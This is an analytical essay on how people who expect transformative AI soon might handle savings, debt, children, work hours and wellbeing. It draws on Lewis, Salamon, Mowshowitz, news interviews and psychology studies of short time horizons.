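In *Learning in War-Time*, a sermon given in autumn 1939, the scholar and Christian writer C. S. Lewis told Oxford students beginning degrees they might not live to finish that the war had made their situation more obvious but not fundamentally new. He argued that people have always lived with danger, and would never have started looking for knowledge and beauty if they had waited until they were safe.

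Lewis warned the students about three enemies. The first was excitement, which made them think about the war when they meant to think about their work, and he told them there would always be some distraction. The second was frustration, the feeling that they wouldn't have time to finish. He replied that nobody ever finishes, and that people work most happily when they take their long-term plans "somewhat lightly" and attend to the present. The third was fear, and he pointed out that all of them were going to die anyway and that war only makes some deaths come earlier.

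Lewis's advice about frustration suits the accountant's degree well. She can enrol and enjoy what she learns this term without making her happiness depend on graduating. His argument about fear is much weaker. He compares a machine-gun bullet now with cancer forty years later, and doubts that dying earlier is what people fear. But those forty years, and any child she might have in them, are most of what the accountant stands to lose.

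The sermon also contains the best argument against making emergency work one's whole life. Lewis believed that people had a duty to take part in the war, and he compared it to the duty to rescue the drowning. Someone may be obliged to learn life-saving, and even to die attempting a rescue, but a person who talked of nothing else and wanted all other activity to stop until everyone could swim would be a monomaniac. While serving in the First World War, Lewis had noticed that people talked less about the Allied cause the closer he got to the front line. He also thought that people who try to suspend ordinary life end up with a worse version of it, for example by reading bad books instead of good ones. Similarly, a campaigner who gives up novels to save time may well spend the evening scrolling through forecasts.

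This doesn't settle how many hours a week she should campaign. A few months of total effort could be justified in a short emergency, and Lewis admits that at some moments no amount of self-control is enough. He also thinks that learning is worthwhile when people offer it to God, so a reader who doesn't share his faith will need another reason to study, such as Wolf's.

Lewis wrote *On Living in an Atomic Age* (1948) for people who feared that nothing would survive the atomic bomb. He tells them to pull themselves together. If the bomb is coming, he argues, they should be "doing sensible and human things" when it arrives, such as working, bathing the children and playing darts with friends, and not huddling together and thinking about bombs.

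Lewis then imagines a reader who objects that the bomb might end civilisation altogether. He replies that the universe will eventually run down and take all life with it. He compares us to passengers on a ship that is certain to sink. They would still care if the boiler might blow up now, but they shouldn't be as shocked as people who thought the ship was going somewhere. A commenter on an online copy of the essay points out that it matters a great deal if humanity dies out thousands or millions of times sooner than it otherwise would. Most of the people who could ever live might live in the time lost. Lewis also argues that there must be something beyond nature, because otherwise human values would be as meaningless as the atoms that produced them. Anyone who rejects that argument can still follow his practical advice about everyday activities such as bathing a child.

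Lewis and Scheffler are mostly talking about different activities, so they disagree less than they seem to. A game of darts is fun while it lasts, so it is among the things Scheffler's argument applies to least. Lewis's examples of brave people don't refute Scheffler either, because the soldiers who combed their hair at Thermopylae expected Sparta to outlive them.

The essay's practical weakness is that its advice covers how to spend an evening but not how to plan for the next thirty years. Someone could follow it while saving for a pension or while running a credit card up to its limit.

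### Living each day as the last

The Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius similarly advised in his *Meditations* living each day as if it were your last, without frenzy, apathy or pretence. Marcus was a Stoic, and the Stoics held that good character is the only true good, so in their view a day of acting well is complete whether or not another follows.

Marcus Aurelius's maxim to live each day as if it were the last, without frenzy, apathy or pretence, would be a terrible planning rule, because nobody would have reason to see a dentist or pay into a pension. Marcus can't have meant it that way, since he spent years on military campaigns and running an empire. The maxim is about the spirit in which people do things, and it works rather well as a check on that. An accountant who snaps at her partner because she thinks there are only four years left to save the world is in a frenzy, and one who leaves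 her post unopened has become apathetic. The warning about pretence also rules out acting calm for others while panicking inside.

Psychologists have tried milder versions of the exercise, in which people treat their time in a place as nearly over. The Stoic version also requires people to believe that losing several decades of life does them no real harm. Few people can believe that, and Lewis told his students not to attempt "stoic indifference".

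### The anti-ageing researcher who quit

In the post *Impending AGI doesn’t make everything else unimportant*, a psychotherapist who helps people working on AI safety describes a researcher called Alex, who seems to be an illustration rather than a real patient. Alex works at a start-up developing anti-ageing drugs, and he comes to believe that AGI will soon either destroy humanity or develop much better drugs than his. Since his work would be useless either way, he resigns and lives off his investments. He stops running, which he did partly for his long-term health, and watches Netflix instead. Eventually he wonders whether it makes sense to floss. He becomes more and more depressed.

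His argument fails because it allows for only two outcomes. His work is useless only if there is no chance that humanity survives and his drugs help someone before AI produces better ones. But AI might arrive later than he expects, or take longer to produce a safe drug. Suppose he gives a 30% chance to extinction, 40% to AI overtaking him and 30% to everything else. His work then keeps 30% of the value he used to see in it. That steep drop might be a good reason to change jobs, but he needs to compare the research with whatever he would do instead. Alex, who now watches television instead, compares it with a guarantee of success that he never had.

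The argument about running is worse, because Alex didn't run only as an investment. He enjoyed it, and he listened to educational podcasts while he ran. One commenter on the post, who has terminal cancer and has long expected AI to end in doom, makes no long-term investments but still thinks looking after one's health is always worthwhile because it makes life better now. Alex also draws the wrong conclusion from the hopeful half of his prediction, because the prospect of better drugs is a reason to stay healthy until they arrive.

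The psychotherapist thinks invented meaning works fine as a general remedy. The rules of football are arbitrary, yet they give 22 people something to care about. But Scheffler thinks games may appeal to people partly because they are a break from things that really matter, so they might lose their appeal if nothing else seemed to matter. Another commenter doubts that the remedy would work even if AI turns out well, and imagines painters watching robots in the next room paint better and faster than they do. Someone replied that people still play chess, although computers beat them. The chess example is more help to someone who paints for pleasure than to someone like Alex, who wanted to cure something.

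The post's two practical examples are more convincing than its theory. Alex makes up with his brother after years of silence, and he volunteers to help homeless people find work and housing. Both acts benefit other people straight away, so neither requires him to invent a meaning or change his mind about AI.

The post opens with the physicist Richard Feynman, who saw people building a bridge in New York after Hiroshima and thought they were crazy to make anything new. A commenter adds the end of the quotation, where Feynman says ironically that building bridges has been "useless" for almost forty years now, and that he is glad other people went ahead. The years without a war don't prove his fear was unreasonable, since one might have come. But a bridge is useful from the day it opens, so even if war had come ten years later, people would have been able to use the bridge until then.

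## What people who expect it soon do and advise

Nate Soares thinks AI will probably kill everyone, and he doesn't save for retirement. He is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to make advanced AI behave as intended. He puts the chance that humanity has less than a decade left at more than 50%. He still has a 401(k), an American workplace retirement account, from his time as an engineer at Google, but he hasn't paid into it for about ten years, according to *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026).

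Rather than living for the moment, he says he does everything he can to prevent the catastrophe and doesn't think it is inevitable. He adapts Lewis's line to say that the bomb should find people "lobbying our governments for nuclear nonproliferation treaties".

For anyone tempted to copy him, it matters that those ten years have passed and he could have been saving throughout them. If the accountant skipped the first ten of her 30 years of pension contributions and transformative AI did not arrive, she would have to contribute about 20% of her salary instead of 10% for the remaining 20 years to catch up. This again assumes that her investments grow by 5% a year after inflation.

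### What people have changed

Rob Price interviewed people who are changing their plans because they expect transformative AI soon for Business Insider's *Get hot, do drugs, build a bunker* (2025), and the Chinese blog 不懂经 published a translation, *他们不交社保了，还准备把储蓄都花光*, in 2026. Kokotajlo, *AI 2027*'s lead author, stopped saving for retirement in 2020, when he was 28 and his timeline was shortening fast. He has a lot of money, much of it from company shares, and plans to own less each year. Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, has also stopped saving for retirement, because he can't picture the money sitting in an account until he is 60. People with shares in AI companies or salaries from them can more easily afford to be wrong about this than, for example, an accountant can.

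Other people in Price's report reacted very differently to similar forecasts. "Henry", a pseudonymous AI safety researcher, thinks there is about a 50% chance that AI will threaten all human life within a few years. He has sworn off dating, gives a third of his income to AI safety nonprofits, and is building a shelter against engineered diseases. Aella, a sex researcher and sex worker with a large online following, is gradually spending her savings. According to 不懂经, she exercises less, has tried hard drugs she would once have avoided, and takes more sleeping pills although she worries about dementia. She finds this freeing in some ways, but says she can only glance at the danger and grieve a little at a time.

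Haroon Choudery, who runs an AI start-up, sees the next few years as his last chance to build wealth for his children. David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, doubts the dramatic forecasts but saves more because of the uncertainty. People with short timelines respond in different ways. Henry is doing emergency work, Aella is spending her savings, and Choudery is trying to earn money quickly.

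Over a few months, one forum contributor came to expect transformative AI about 20 years sooner, which felt like receiving a terminal diagnosis. They sought counselling, and antidepressants helped. They still save for retirement but spend more freely, throw more parties for people they love, and are moving into AI work. Another contributor spends two-thirds of their time in San Francisco, away from their wife and child in Boston, a sacrifice they wouldn't normally make for a career. Their mood has mostly recovered, though they still feel small flashes of sadness every day.

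Tobes (2024), in *No-one in my org puts money in their pension*, recalls meeting a cheerful alignment researcher at a party in 2022. Nobody at the researcher's workplace took more than the minimum pension, because they all doubted they would need it. By the following February, Tobes was waking most mornings with a vague sense of doom and picturing swarms of killer drones over London. Tobes mentions AI as one possible cause, along with the dark winter, a tendency to be anxious, and a project without secure funding.

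The memoir also describes a PhD student in machine learning who was miserable because he thought AI would kill him and because everyone in his lab called that science fiction. A year later he had left the PhD and felt much better, although he still thought AI would probably kill him. One case can't prove why he improved, but it can't have been because his forecast became more hopeful.

Accounts like these show that a reaction is possible and how the person explains it, but not how common it is, because journalists look for striking cases and people who carried on as before have little reason to write about it. The answer can also depend on who is asked. After Elon Musk said that AI would make retirement saving irrelevant, Business Insider's *Trust AI enough to bet your retirement?* asked newsletter readers whether they would keep saving, and about 94% of the roughly 200 who replied said they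 would. At the workplace Tobes heard about, apparently everyone was saving as little as possible. We can't infer much about people in general from either group.

These accounts are also poor evidence about causes. The consultant Jason Liu told Price that embracing leisure is more or less how he thinks about AI, and he has taken up jiu-jitsu and ceramics. But a hand injury had already ended his career as a software engineer. The accounts probably also make spending down savings look better than it is, because the pleasures come first and none of these people has yet reached 65 without savings.

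### Salamon on emergencies

Henry's choices make sense only if AI is the kind of emergency that justifies putting a life on hold. Anna Salamon explains when that is a good idea in *What should you change in response to an "emergency"?* (2022). She had been trying to get people to work on AI safety since about 2008, and many of them told her they had suspended parts of normal life because of it.

People can do more of one narrow task for a while by skipping meals, sleep, exercise, housework and leisure, running up credit card debt, or calling in favours from friends, but this leaves them worse off later. Whether it works depends on how long the emergency lasts. Someone with five hours to solve a problem may do best to stay up all night, but someone with a year will get more done by sleeping normally.

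It also depends on whether they know what to do. Salamon's example is someone who will lose their home unless they pay the mortgage. The remedy is clear, so it may be worth working far too many hours at a mind-numbing job. When the remedy is unclear, people should protect their general abilities, such as health, friendships, curiosity and range of skills, because nobody knows which of these will be useful. This holds even if the emergency is short and very important.

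Salamon thought AI risk failed both tests for most people. She wouldn't have been surprised if the most dangerous period came within a couple of years or after more than thirty. But she based her conclusion more on how little was known about what would help. She suspected that most people burning themselves out on a particular plan might contribute as much over five years by building up their general abilities instead.

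Her point about time is weaker now for anyone who expects superhuman AI researchers in 2027, but the one about the remedy doesn't depend on the date. Both conditions can still hold for particular tasks. If the accountant is campaigning for an AI bill three weeks before the vote, she knows what to do and when the work will end, so a few late nights are reasonable.

Salamon had herself made the mistake of planning for a sprint. In 2009 she told herself that she only needed to work hard for about five years, or perhaps ten, because by then she would be a negligible part of the effort, so it seemed all right to cut corners. Thirteen years later, she still thought her contribution mattered.

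An emergency can also be good for people. Salamon had heard that a brush with death sometimes makes people more aware of what matters to them, and she suspected that some people turn to AI risk hoping for a similar effect. She distinguishes a useful wake-up call from burnout by whether the changes are unusually good or unusually bad for a person's long-term abilities. After a wake-up call, people might find courage, see friends now instead of later, face small conflicts, exercise, and keep their home in a state that suits them. People who are burning out might rely on stimulants, live in a home nobody would want, and say they have no time to exercise or read a textbook.

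By this test, the contributor who got counselling and threw more parties seems to have woken up, while exercising less and taking more sleeping pills looks like borrowing from the future. The test is useful because people can apply it without deciding when transformative AI will arrive. But it measures what they can do, so someone might pass it while feeling wretched.

Salamon calls her post a mixture of straightforward reasoning and "hard-to-justify personal opinions". Her two principles are reasoning that anyone can check against other emergencies. In 2022, she judged that nobody had a good map of how to make AI safe. Her claim that many people lose the ability to have serious hobbies after they start worrying about AI is an impression. When a reader asked how many cases she knew of, she could easily think of five people who had told her so unprompted, and perhaps 20 more about whom she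 was partly guessing.

She had the most trouble justifying her warning against setting aside one's deepest personal goals, such as finding a partner or having children. She thinks doing so can damage a person's ability to care about anything, partly because of her own experience. In about 2016 she badly wanted to try for a child, but short timelines and her work on AI safety seemed to be reasons to wait. She examined her feelings with every technique she knew and consulted people around her. When she checked with them again a few years later, the decision to wait still seemed to have worked. But she ended up in what she calls a "bleached out depression", which she attributes partly to that decision.

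This is one person's explanation of her own depression, and she might have become depressed anyway. But her story is a reason to be wary of early reports of how well a sacrifice is going, because she had looked for exactly this harm, with help, and missed it.

Several readers doubted that AI risk was causing the burnout. One pointed out that people in this community are prone to depression, and asked whether they would neglect themselves no matter what they worked on. Salamon agreed that it would be good to know more about the causes. Another reader, Ben Pace, blamed bad working conditions, such as heavy pressure, little power or management, and broken promises of support. If he is right, someone who burns out in AI safety might need a better employer more than they need to believe that transformative AI is further away. Salamon added that she had sometimes heard people use the emergency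 to justify not fixing bad conditions.

Pace also doubted that ordinary free time builds abilities in the way Salamon described, because people spend much of it watching videos and texting friends, which makes them happy for a while but doesn't prepare them for anything. That objection is fair if free time is meant to help with AI, but the accountant's evening with friends doesn't need to have strategic value. Salamon was mainly arguing about what would help humanity survive. If she is right, the healthier choice is usually also the more useful one. People who reject her view of what is useful still have to decide how much of their health to give up.

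### The case for urgency

The best argument for emergency work is that it may be worth doing even if it is bad for the person doing it. If the next few years largely decide how AI turns out, work done now could matter far more than the same work done later. Billions of people would benefit, though only the person doing the work would bear the exhaustion. People admire doctors who wear themselves out in an epidemic without thinking it is good for them. According to 不懂经, Henry expects many people to look back on these years and wonder why they didn't leave their jobs while they could still make a difference. On this view, it is reasonable to ask whether the work is healthy, but the answer doesn't settle what to do.

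In reply to Salamon, a commenter called Buck gave a more concrete version of the argument, while stressing that he was very unsure of it. He wrote that some people are good enough for an AI safety job only if they work obsessively for 60 hours a week, and wouldn't be hired if they worked 35 hours. For them, it might be best to try 60 hours and leave the field for good if they burn out. His argument is more plausible if many more people will want to do the work later, because early effort would then be especially valuable.

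If the accountant campaigns for 60 hours a week and burns out permanently after two years, the total work equals three years at a steady 40 hours a week. If AI's course is settled within two years, the sprint gets 50% more done than the steady pace. If it takes ten years, the steady pace gets more than three times as much done. At even odds between the two, the sprint comes out ahead only if an hour's work matters more than seven times as much in the short case as in the long one. That is possible, but the calculation favors the sprint by assuming that people work as well when tired as when rested.

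Buck's point about hiring could change the result, because a steady pace achieves little if no employer will accept it. Salamon replied that no single project accounted for most of what mattered in AI safety. Someone who narrowly misses out on a job can do useful work elsewhere, and whoever narrowly gets it adds only what the next candidate would not have. She also thought the work needed people who notice subtle mistakes and can change their minds, and she expected people working 35 hours a week to do this better than people working 60. But she agreed that long hours would probably achieve more if everything depended on one engineering project over a year or two.

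Other readers questioned whether long hours achieve as much as they seem to. One argued that AI safety most needs new insights, which don't seem to come in proportion to hours worked, and gave the mathematician June Huh as an extreme example. Another described a "Reverse Marshmallow Test". In the original test, a child who resists eating one marshmallow gets two later. In the commenter's version, people proud of their discipline have to resist overwork, because staying late feels virtuous tonight but makes tomorrow worse. Nisan, another commenter, thought it unwise to take a 60-hour job just to see whether it causes burnout, and suggested trying several jobs and noticing which features are energising.

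Urgency can also lead people to choose the wrong work. One protest organiser complains that people who are frantic about short timelines lose patience with protests, which take years to build, and pin their hopes on a single post going viral. Some tell themselves they only have to keep going for three years, and they can become so exhausted that they start to see an upside to dying. Anyone who reaches that point needs help straight away, whatever they believe about AI.

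Rob Bensinger, another commenter, objected to the idea that preventing catastrophe is self-sacrifice, since he would like AI not to kill him or his family. He argued that a parent who wants a child to go to college should save money and also look for ways to reduce the risk that the child dies first. He thinks many people separate AI from daily life so completely that they act as if only one of them were real. He also wanted advice to recognize that, for some people, "making huge life-changes" to prevent extinction is the healthiest option.

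Bensinger is right that the danger is personal, although one person's effort hardly changes their own odds. His point about health is stronger. Holly Elmore, executive director of the protest group Pause AI, told Price that AI helped end her marriage. She and her husband, Ronny Fernandez, both took the risk seriously but disagreed about how to reduce it, and she felt that she couldn't continue her work if they stayed together. Fernandez described resentment on both sides, and the marriage had other problems too. Elmore's convictions gave her clear priorities and a sense of purpose, and she liked living that way, but her account can't show how the same work would affect anyone else.

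AI is a much better reason to change jobs than to give up sleep. For most people, long hours make sense only when they have a defined task with an end date and know how they will recover.

There is also reason to be wary of people who declare an emergency. Salamon suspects that claims of emergency spread partly because they come with instructions to drop everything and pass the message on, as chain letters do. If so, people will hear about more emergencies than there are, though any particular claim may still be true. She suggests treating a demand for urgent sacrifice as warily as a request for money. Thorstad gave Price a similar warning about clever, like-minded people who live together, work together and follow the same forums and podcasts. Pace noticed that he found emergencies attractive because in a fire the choices are easy and he doesn't have to take responsibility for the rest of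 his life.

### Mowshowitz on pensions, debt and children

Most people who worry about AI want to know whether to pay into a pension, not whether to choose a 60-hour job or a 35-hour one. Zvi Mowshowitz answered questions like this in *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried* (2023). He thought catastrophe was very likely if anyone built human-level AI reasonably soon, but he still argued that "Normal Life is Worth Living."

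Some of his reasons are arguments that anyone can check. An ordinary future might happen, and family members and employers rely on a person being ready for it. Someone who has made choices they can't undo will find it hard to admit they were wrong. Spending money earlier or taking on debt helps a little at first, but each further step helps less while the costs grow, much as in the savings calculation.

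His other reasons are impressions of how people feel. He says that being unprepared for a normal future is stressful now, and that people who live as if there were no normal tomorrow lose their ability to relate to others. He also thinks that just trying to have a good time doesn't work, because it can be fun for a day, a month or "perhaps a year", but then it feels empty and people dread the future. He admits that people differ. Aella's sense of freedom is one apparent exception, though she was still experiencing it when she spoke to Price.

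Even if Mowshowitz is right about the emptiness, it matters only to people who live long enough to feel it. In 2023 he could say that the shortest timelines he had seen left plenty of time for the consequences to catch up. Some people now fear an AI takeover within a year, and someone certain of that could have their fun before it began to feel empty, but almost nobody has grounds for such certainty. Even if the accountant gave an 80% chance to everyone dying within two years, far higher than her actual estimate, she would still need a plan for the other 20%. A commenter on Annapurna's *Has anyone here stopped saving for retirement?* (2026) makes this argument, and is trying to be more careful with money because of AI. The question was posted on 18 November 2026, after forecasts had shortened again, and the first two people to reply were both against stopping.

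Mowshowitz says people should still save most of what they would otherwise have saved for retirement. He prefers to call this building up assets, because money could be valuable in a strange future as well as an ordinary one. A reply in *Rational retirement plans* also recommends that people who expect AI soon save somewhat less, but not stop saving.

American retirement accounts are easier to withdraw from early than many people think. Mowshowitz says that emptying one early costs 10% of the money plus the tax due, and takes about a week. After enough years, the tax advantages outweigh the penalty. A commenter on *No one in my org puts money in their pension*, a copy of Tobes's essay on another forum, explains that savers with a Roth 401(k) account may be able to move it and then withdraw their own contributions tax-free. This doesn't help the accountant, whose pension is locked until she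 is nearly 60. She would need to check what access she has before following American advice.

Mowshowitz advises against taking on debt, except for a mortgage. Suppose someone borrows money due in 2033. If they intend to repay it if the world is still there, they have to start preparing now, so they haven't gained much. If they don't intend to repay it, they will be in serious trouble if their forecast was too early. Mowshowitz applies this even to Eliezer Yudkowsky, the co-founder of Soares's institute, who in 2023 thought that AI would almost certainly kill everyone and would have been very surprised if it took until after 2050. That view still leaves a good chance that the loan comes due first.

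A mortgage is different because it usually offers a low rate and good tax treatment, and the borrower gets a house. But it ties up money and makes moving harder. Mowshowitz suggests asking how hard it would be, psychologically, to undo the purchase, which is useful for someone who may want to change jobs or cities as AI develops.

He also favors having children, except for a handful of people who are uniquely placed to reduce the risk. He argues that children give their parents hope and something to protect, and that missing out on them is deeply sad. They take up time, but there is a limit to how much creative work anyone can do in a day. He would rather exist briefly than never exist. He wouldn't hide the danger from his own children, but he sees no point in stressing to a child that they may not grow up.

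The first part of this is about the parents' happiness, and it will be true only for some people. Whether a short life is better than none is a separate moral question, and his preference about his own existence doesn't settle it for the accountant's child. A reader of Salamon's post noticed that the discussion there treated children mainly as a goal of their parents and hardly mentioned whether people who expect disaster should bring a child into it. *When is it worth personally preparing for AI disasters* concludes that having children is probably good despite the risk, but its author wants to think about it more before having any.

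Waiting carries a risk from declining fertility and, if Salamon's experience is any guide, can also do psychological harm. So if the accountant and her partner want a child and have decided that the risk of having one is acceptable, uncertainty about AI is a poor reason to wait.

Advice about careers has aged much faster than advice about savings or children. In 2023 Mowshowitz suggested that people who couldn't code should probably learn. Marketplace's *How AI true believers are preparing for an economic revolution* (2023) reports that Joshua Clymer told a former classmate there would be no computer science job waiting for him. Clymer was on a gap year from a maths and computer science degree at Columbia University and didn't expect to go back. More recently, Jasmine Sun asked AI researchers what they would tell a normal 17-year-old, and almost all of them had no idea, according to Qureshi's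 introduction to an interview with her. People who build AI may be well placed to predict what it will do without being good at giving career advice.

### Living slowly and bringing things forward

Mowshowitz thinks people who shut AI out of their minds lose something, but usually do better than those who overreact. Sarah, who writes the Substack newsletter *Longer Ramblings*, defends shutting it out on purpose. She describes a Fast World, in which AI transforms everything within a few years, and a Slow World, in which there is always another year. She argues that people trying to reduce the risk should work in the Fast World but not live there. She can bear it for minutes or hours before her mind returns to the Slow World.

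Her best argument is that if she privately assumed everyone had two years to live, a friend's engagement or a loved one's death would matter less to her. Being happy for the friend means imagining decades of marriage, and grieving means imagining the years without the person who died. She also worries that she would come to see students and commuters as swimmers who haven't noticed a tsunami, and pity them for plans that might turn out to be sensible.

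She adds that people who think they have little time make impulsive choices about money, sex and alcohol, and overlook opportunities that take longer to produce results. Finally, she prefers a slow life, with coffee in bed on Sundays and the same pub every other weekend. She knows this is a matter of taste, and says thinking about short timelines has also made her appreciate the world more.

Sarah calls her approach a form of denial and writes that she wants to "delude myself as thoroughly as I can". This goes further than assuming a normal future to fill in a pension form, and Bensinger objects to this separation. But Sarah doesn't need the delusion. The accountant can enjoy a friend's wedding fully without estimating the couple's chance of reaching their silver anniversary, just as people enjoy ordinary weddings without thinking about divorce rates. The danger comes when she applies the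 Slow World's assumptions to decisions that belong in the other world, for example if she takes out a loan for a seven-year qualification without asking whether the job will still exist.

A regular day off is a more modest way to keep the two apart. In the discussion of Salamon's post, one reader quoted an argument that the Jewish Sabbath works as an alarm, because someone who can never manage a day without work may be in a permanent state of emergency without realising it. Another reader, who keeps the Sabbath, often finds it the most productive day of the week, although they can't go online or write anything down. A campaigner who isn't religious could use the same check. If she can't take Saturdays off for months, she isn't in the kind of short emergency that justifies working without a day off.

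Preparing for disasters can also have a limit. *When is it worth personally preparing for AI disasters* suggests spending perhaps a week and a few hundred pounds on becoming more resilient, then going back to preventing the disasters. Henry's shelter could cost nearly $10,000 with three years of food. The smaller plan has a clear end, so it is less likely to keep someone thinking about catastrophe every weekend.

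People can live slowly and still do some things sooner. Mowshowitz recommends doing the most important things on one's bucket list early and giving fun a somewhat higher priority. John-Clark Levin's *Eleven Practical Ways to Prepare for AGI* recommends putting time with grandparents ahead of, for example, hiking in the Andes. If AI leads to medicine that lets people live to a healthy 200, there will be plenty of time to hike, but most people now in their 80s and 90s won't live long enough to benefit.

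Levin's example assumes that things go well. If AI kills everyone, the accountant misses the Andes too, which is a reason to take the trip early if she can easily afford it. Visiting her grandmother is the better choice because the reason to go doesn't depend on the forecast. Her grandmother is unlikely to be alive in fifteen years in any of the futures the accountant is worried about, including the ordinary one, and the train ticket costs very little.

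## Experiments on short time horizons and uncertainty

In some experiments, psychologists ask people to treat a part of their life as nearly over, then measure how they feel. These experiments come closest to testing whether it is healthier to act as if time is short, although the part of life was usually their time at university.

### A last month on campus

The psychologist Jaime Kurtz recruited college seniors six weeks before they graduated, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Making the Most of It*. *Reframing the ordinary* (Layous, Kurtz and colleagues, 2018) explains that some students read that only 1,200 hours remained and others that they still had a tenth of a year. The 1,200 hours is actually longer (50 days against about 37), so any difference had to come from the wording. The students who read about hours did more college activities in their remaining time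 and reported being happier than the others.

The effect may not be very reliable. Kurtz (2007), in *Looking to the future to Appreciate the Present*, reported three graduation studies in which students also expressed gratitude for college life. Those who thought of graduation as near spent more time with friends and took scenic routes to class, but the results were "not entirely consistent across studies".

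Kurtz's explanation is *savouring*, noticing a pleasant experience and deliberately enjoying it more, for example by lingering over a view. People rarely savour ordinary life because they get used to it. In *Time's scarcity promotes emotional savoring*, Kurtz argues that a shortage of time creates a "now or never" motivation, and that thinking about the end of a phase of life can be enough to create it, without a brush with death.

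College seniors face a real departure, so Layous and colleagues tested whether an imagined one would also increase well-being. They randomly divided 139 undergraduates, most of them first-year women, into two groups. One group imagined moving far away in 30 days and planned the month as their last chance for a long while to enjoy the people and places around them. Their instructions said this needn't take much money or extra time. The other group kept a factual log of their usual activities. The researchers told both groups that the exercise should increase well-being, so that both would expect to benefit.

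One student in the "last month" group walked to class instead of taking the bus, went stargazing, ate Taco Bell with a roommate and studied hard for a health exam. In the first week, 88% of the group spent time with friends.

The researchers combined life satisfaction, positive emotions and negative emotions into a single score. Over six weeks, including a two-week follow-up, this score rose by 0.46 standard deviations in the "last month" group and 0.21 in the logging group. The difference of 0.25 is small. If the groups had started with the same average score, the average "last month" student would have ended up happier than about 60% of the students who kept logs.

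Even that small difference only just reached statistical significance, and a study of this size had only a 52% chance of detecting it. Layous and colleagues call their findings preliminary. Judging by the group averages, more than half of the "last month" group's gain also came in the two weeks after the month ended, which is odd if the approaching deadline caused it.

It also isn't clear what helped. The "last month" students were told to see their friends and do their favourite things, which might make people happier whether or not they imagine moving away. Layous and colleagues suggest adding a group that plans enjoyable activities without imagining an ending. West, Mogilner and DeVoe (2020) tried something similar in three experiments. People who treated a weekend "like a vacation" were happier back at work on Monday than those who treated it like a regular weekend, though they may have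 guessed what the researchers hoped to find. If that result is real, the accountant could get much of the benefit by planning a good month, whatever she believes about 2030.

### What people want when time looks short

According to the psychologist Laura Carstensen's *socioemotional selectivity theory*, people who see a long future ahead want to explore, learn and meet new people, while people who see little time ahead care more about the present, close relationships and whatever is emotionally meaningful. This would help explain why older people tend to report better emotional well-being than younger people despite the hardships of ageing. But the theory is about time horizons, not age, so a 30-year-old who expects the world to end soon should want much the same things as a 75-year-old.

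If the theory is right, short timelines could make the accountant lose interest in her master's degree and want to spend more time with her family. That might be pleasant, but it would leave her worse off if the future turned out to be ordinary and she needed the qualification.

Researchers test the theory by asking people whether they would rather spend a free half-hour with a close family member, a new acquaintance with whom they have a lot in common, or a writer whose book they have read. Younger people usually spread their choices fairly evenly, while older people favour the family member. Helene Fung and Carstensen found that this difference faded when events made life seem fragile. Younger people's choices resembled older people's in the United States shortly after the September 11 attacks and in Hong Kong during the 2003 SARS epidemic.

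In *COVID-19 reduced age differences in social motivation*, Jiang and Carstensen (2023) repeated the test on four separate samples of Americans, two at the first peak of the pandemic and two after vaccines arrived. The table shows how many people chose the family member.

| Survey | Aged 18–35 | Aged 60 and over | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | 66% | 77% | 11 |
| May 2020 | 65% | 72% | 7 |
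| March 2021 | 58% | 73% | 15 |
| June 2021 | 51% | 71% | 20 |

Jiang and Carstensen's conclusion that the age difference was absent at the peak is too strong. The 11-point gap in April 2020 wasn't statistically significant, but that survey had only 254 people, about half as many as the survey a year later, in which a 15-point gap was significant. It is safer to conclude that the gap narrowed.

Lockdowns are also a simpler explanation than mortality. The family option was someone "you have not recently seen", and in April 2020 many people were missing their families.

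Still, younger people's preferences moved in the direction the theory predicts and seem to have moved back within about a year. If fear of AI works the same way, the accountant may want to explore again once the danger seems to have passed, which is a reason to postpone the degree rather than rule it out.

The theory also implies that focusing on the present and on close relationships makes people feel better, but Carstensen's own research group has found evidence against a simple version of this. *Limited Future Time Perspective Is Associated with Lower Emotional Well-Being* (Shavit, Barnes and Carstensen, 2022) surveyed 1,101 American adults early in the pandemic. Contrary to the researchers' hypothesis, people who felt they had little time left reported worse emotional well-being at every age. Another pandemic study, *Effects of subjective successful aging on emotional and coping responses*,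 also linked a sense of limited time to more negative emotions and fewer positive ones. *Revisiting the Role of Perceived Time Horizons in Socioemotional Selectivity Theory* (Chu and Carstensen, 2022) acknowledges several similar findings. These findings are all correlations, so low mood could make the future look short, or poor health could cause both.

One way to rescue the theory is to separate feeling that time is running out from valuing the time that is left. *Time Horizons Versus Time Savoring* (Matteson, Chu and Carstensen, 2022) introduced a questionnaire to measure the second and tested it on 1,384 adults. Older people tended to value their time more, which partly accounted for their greater happiness and lower levels of depression. *Future Preoccupation and Well-Being* (Chu, Matteson and Carstensen, 2023), a smaller study of 101 adults, also measured how much people worried about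 preparing for the future. Older people tended to worry about it less, and people who worried less tended to value their time more and have better well-being. Someone who reads every new AI forecast could easily come to worry about preparing for the future without valuing the time they have left.

Spending time with loved ones may help with that. *Momentary Savoring in Daily Life in an Adult Life-Span Sample* (2024) found that people of all ages were more likely to savour moments when they were with someone close to them.

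### Six months to live

Kennedy and Mather (2026), in *About time?*, tested a harsher ending than moving away from campus. They asked students to answer four questions, about topics such as their goals and how they would spend money, as if they had only six more months to live in good health. Other students answered as if they would live to 120, or answered questions unrelated to their future. The six-month version is much closer to acting as if AI will soon kill everyone, but it took about three and a half minutes on average.

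Kennedy and Mather tested whether a short time horizon draws young people's attention towards pleasant things, as age seems to. Students watched a stream of photographs at ten per second and had to spot a landscape turned on its side. People often miss the landscape if an emotionally powerful picture appears just before it. If thinking about having six months left drew more attention to pleasant pictures, those pictures should have caused more misses relative to unpleasant ones. Kennedy and Mather found no such effect in three experiments, with 236, 431 and 259 students.

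Earlier experiments had found an effect, but with slower tasks that gave people time to reflect. So the third experiment added a slower test, in which students described pictures from memory. The exercise had no overall effect on which pictures they remembered. After the six-month version, students who did it first remembered fewer pleasant pictures than unpleasant ones, the opposite of what Kennedy and Mather had predicted.

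The exercise did affect mood, which the first two experiments measured. Compared with planning to live to 120, planning for six months lowered mood by 0.47 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.36 in the other. Compared with the unrelated questions, the drops were 0.29 and 0.23, and only the second was statistically significant. The students don't seem to have taken the premise very seriously, because the exercise didn't change how much future they thought they had left.

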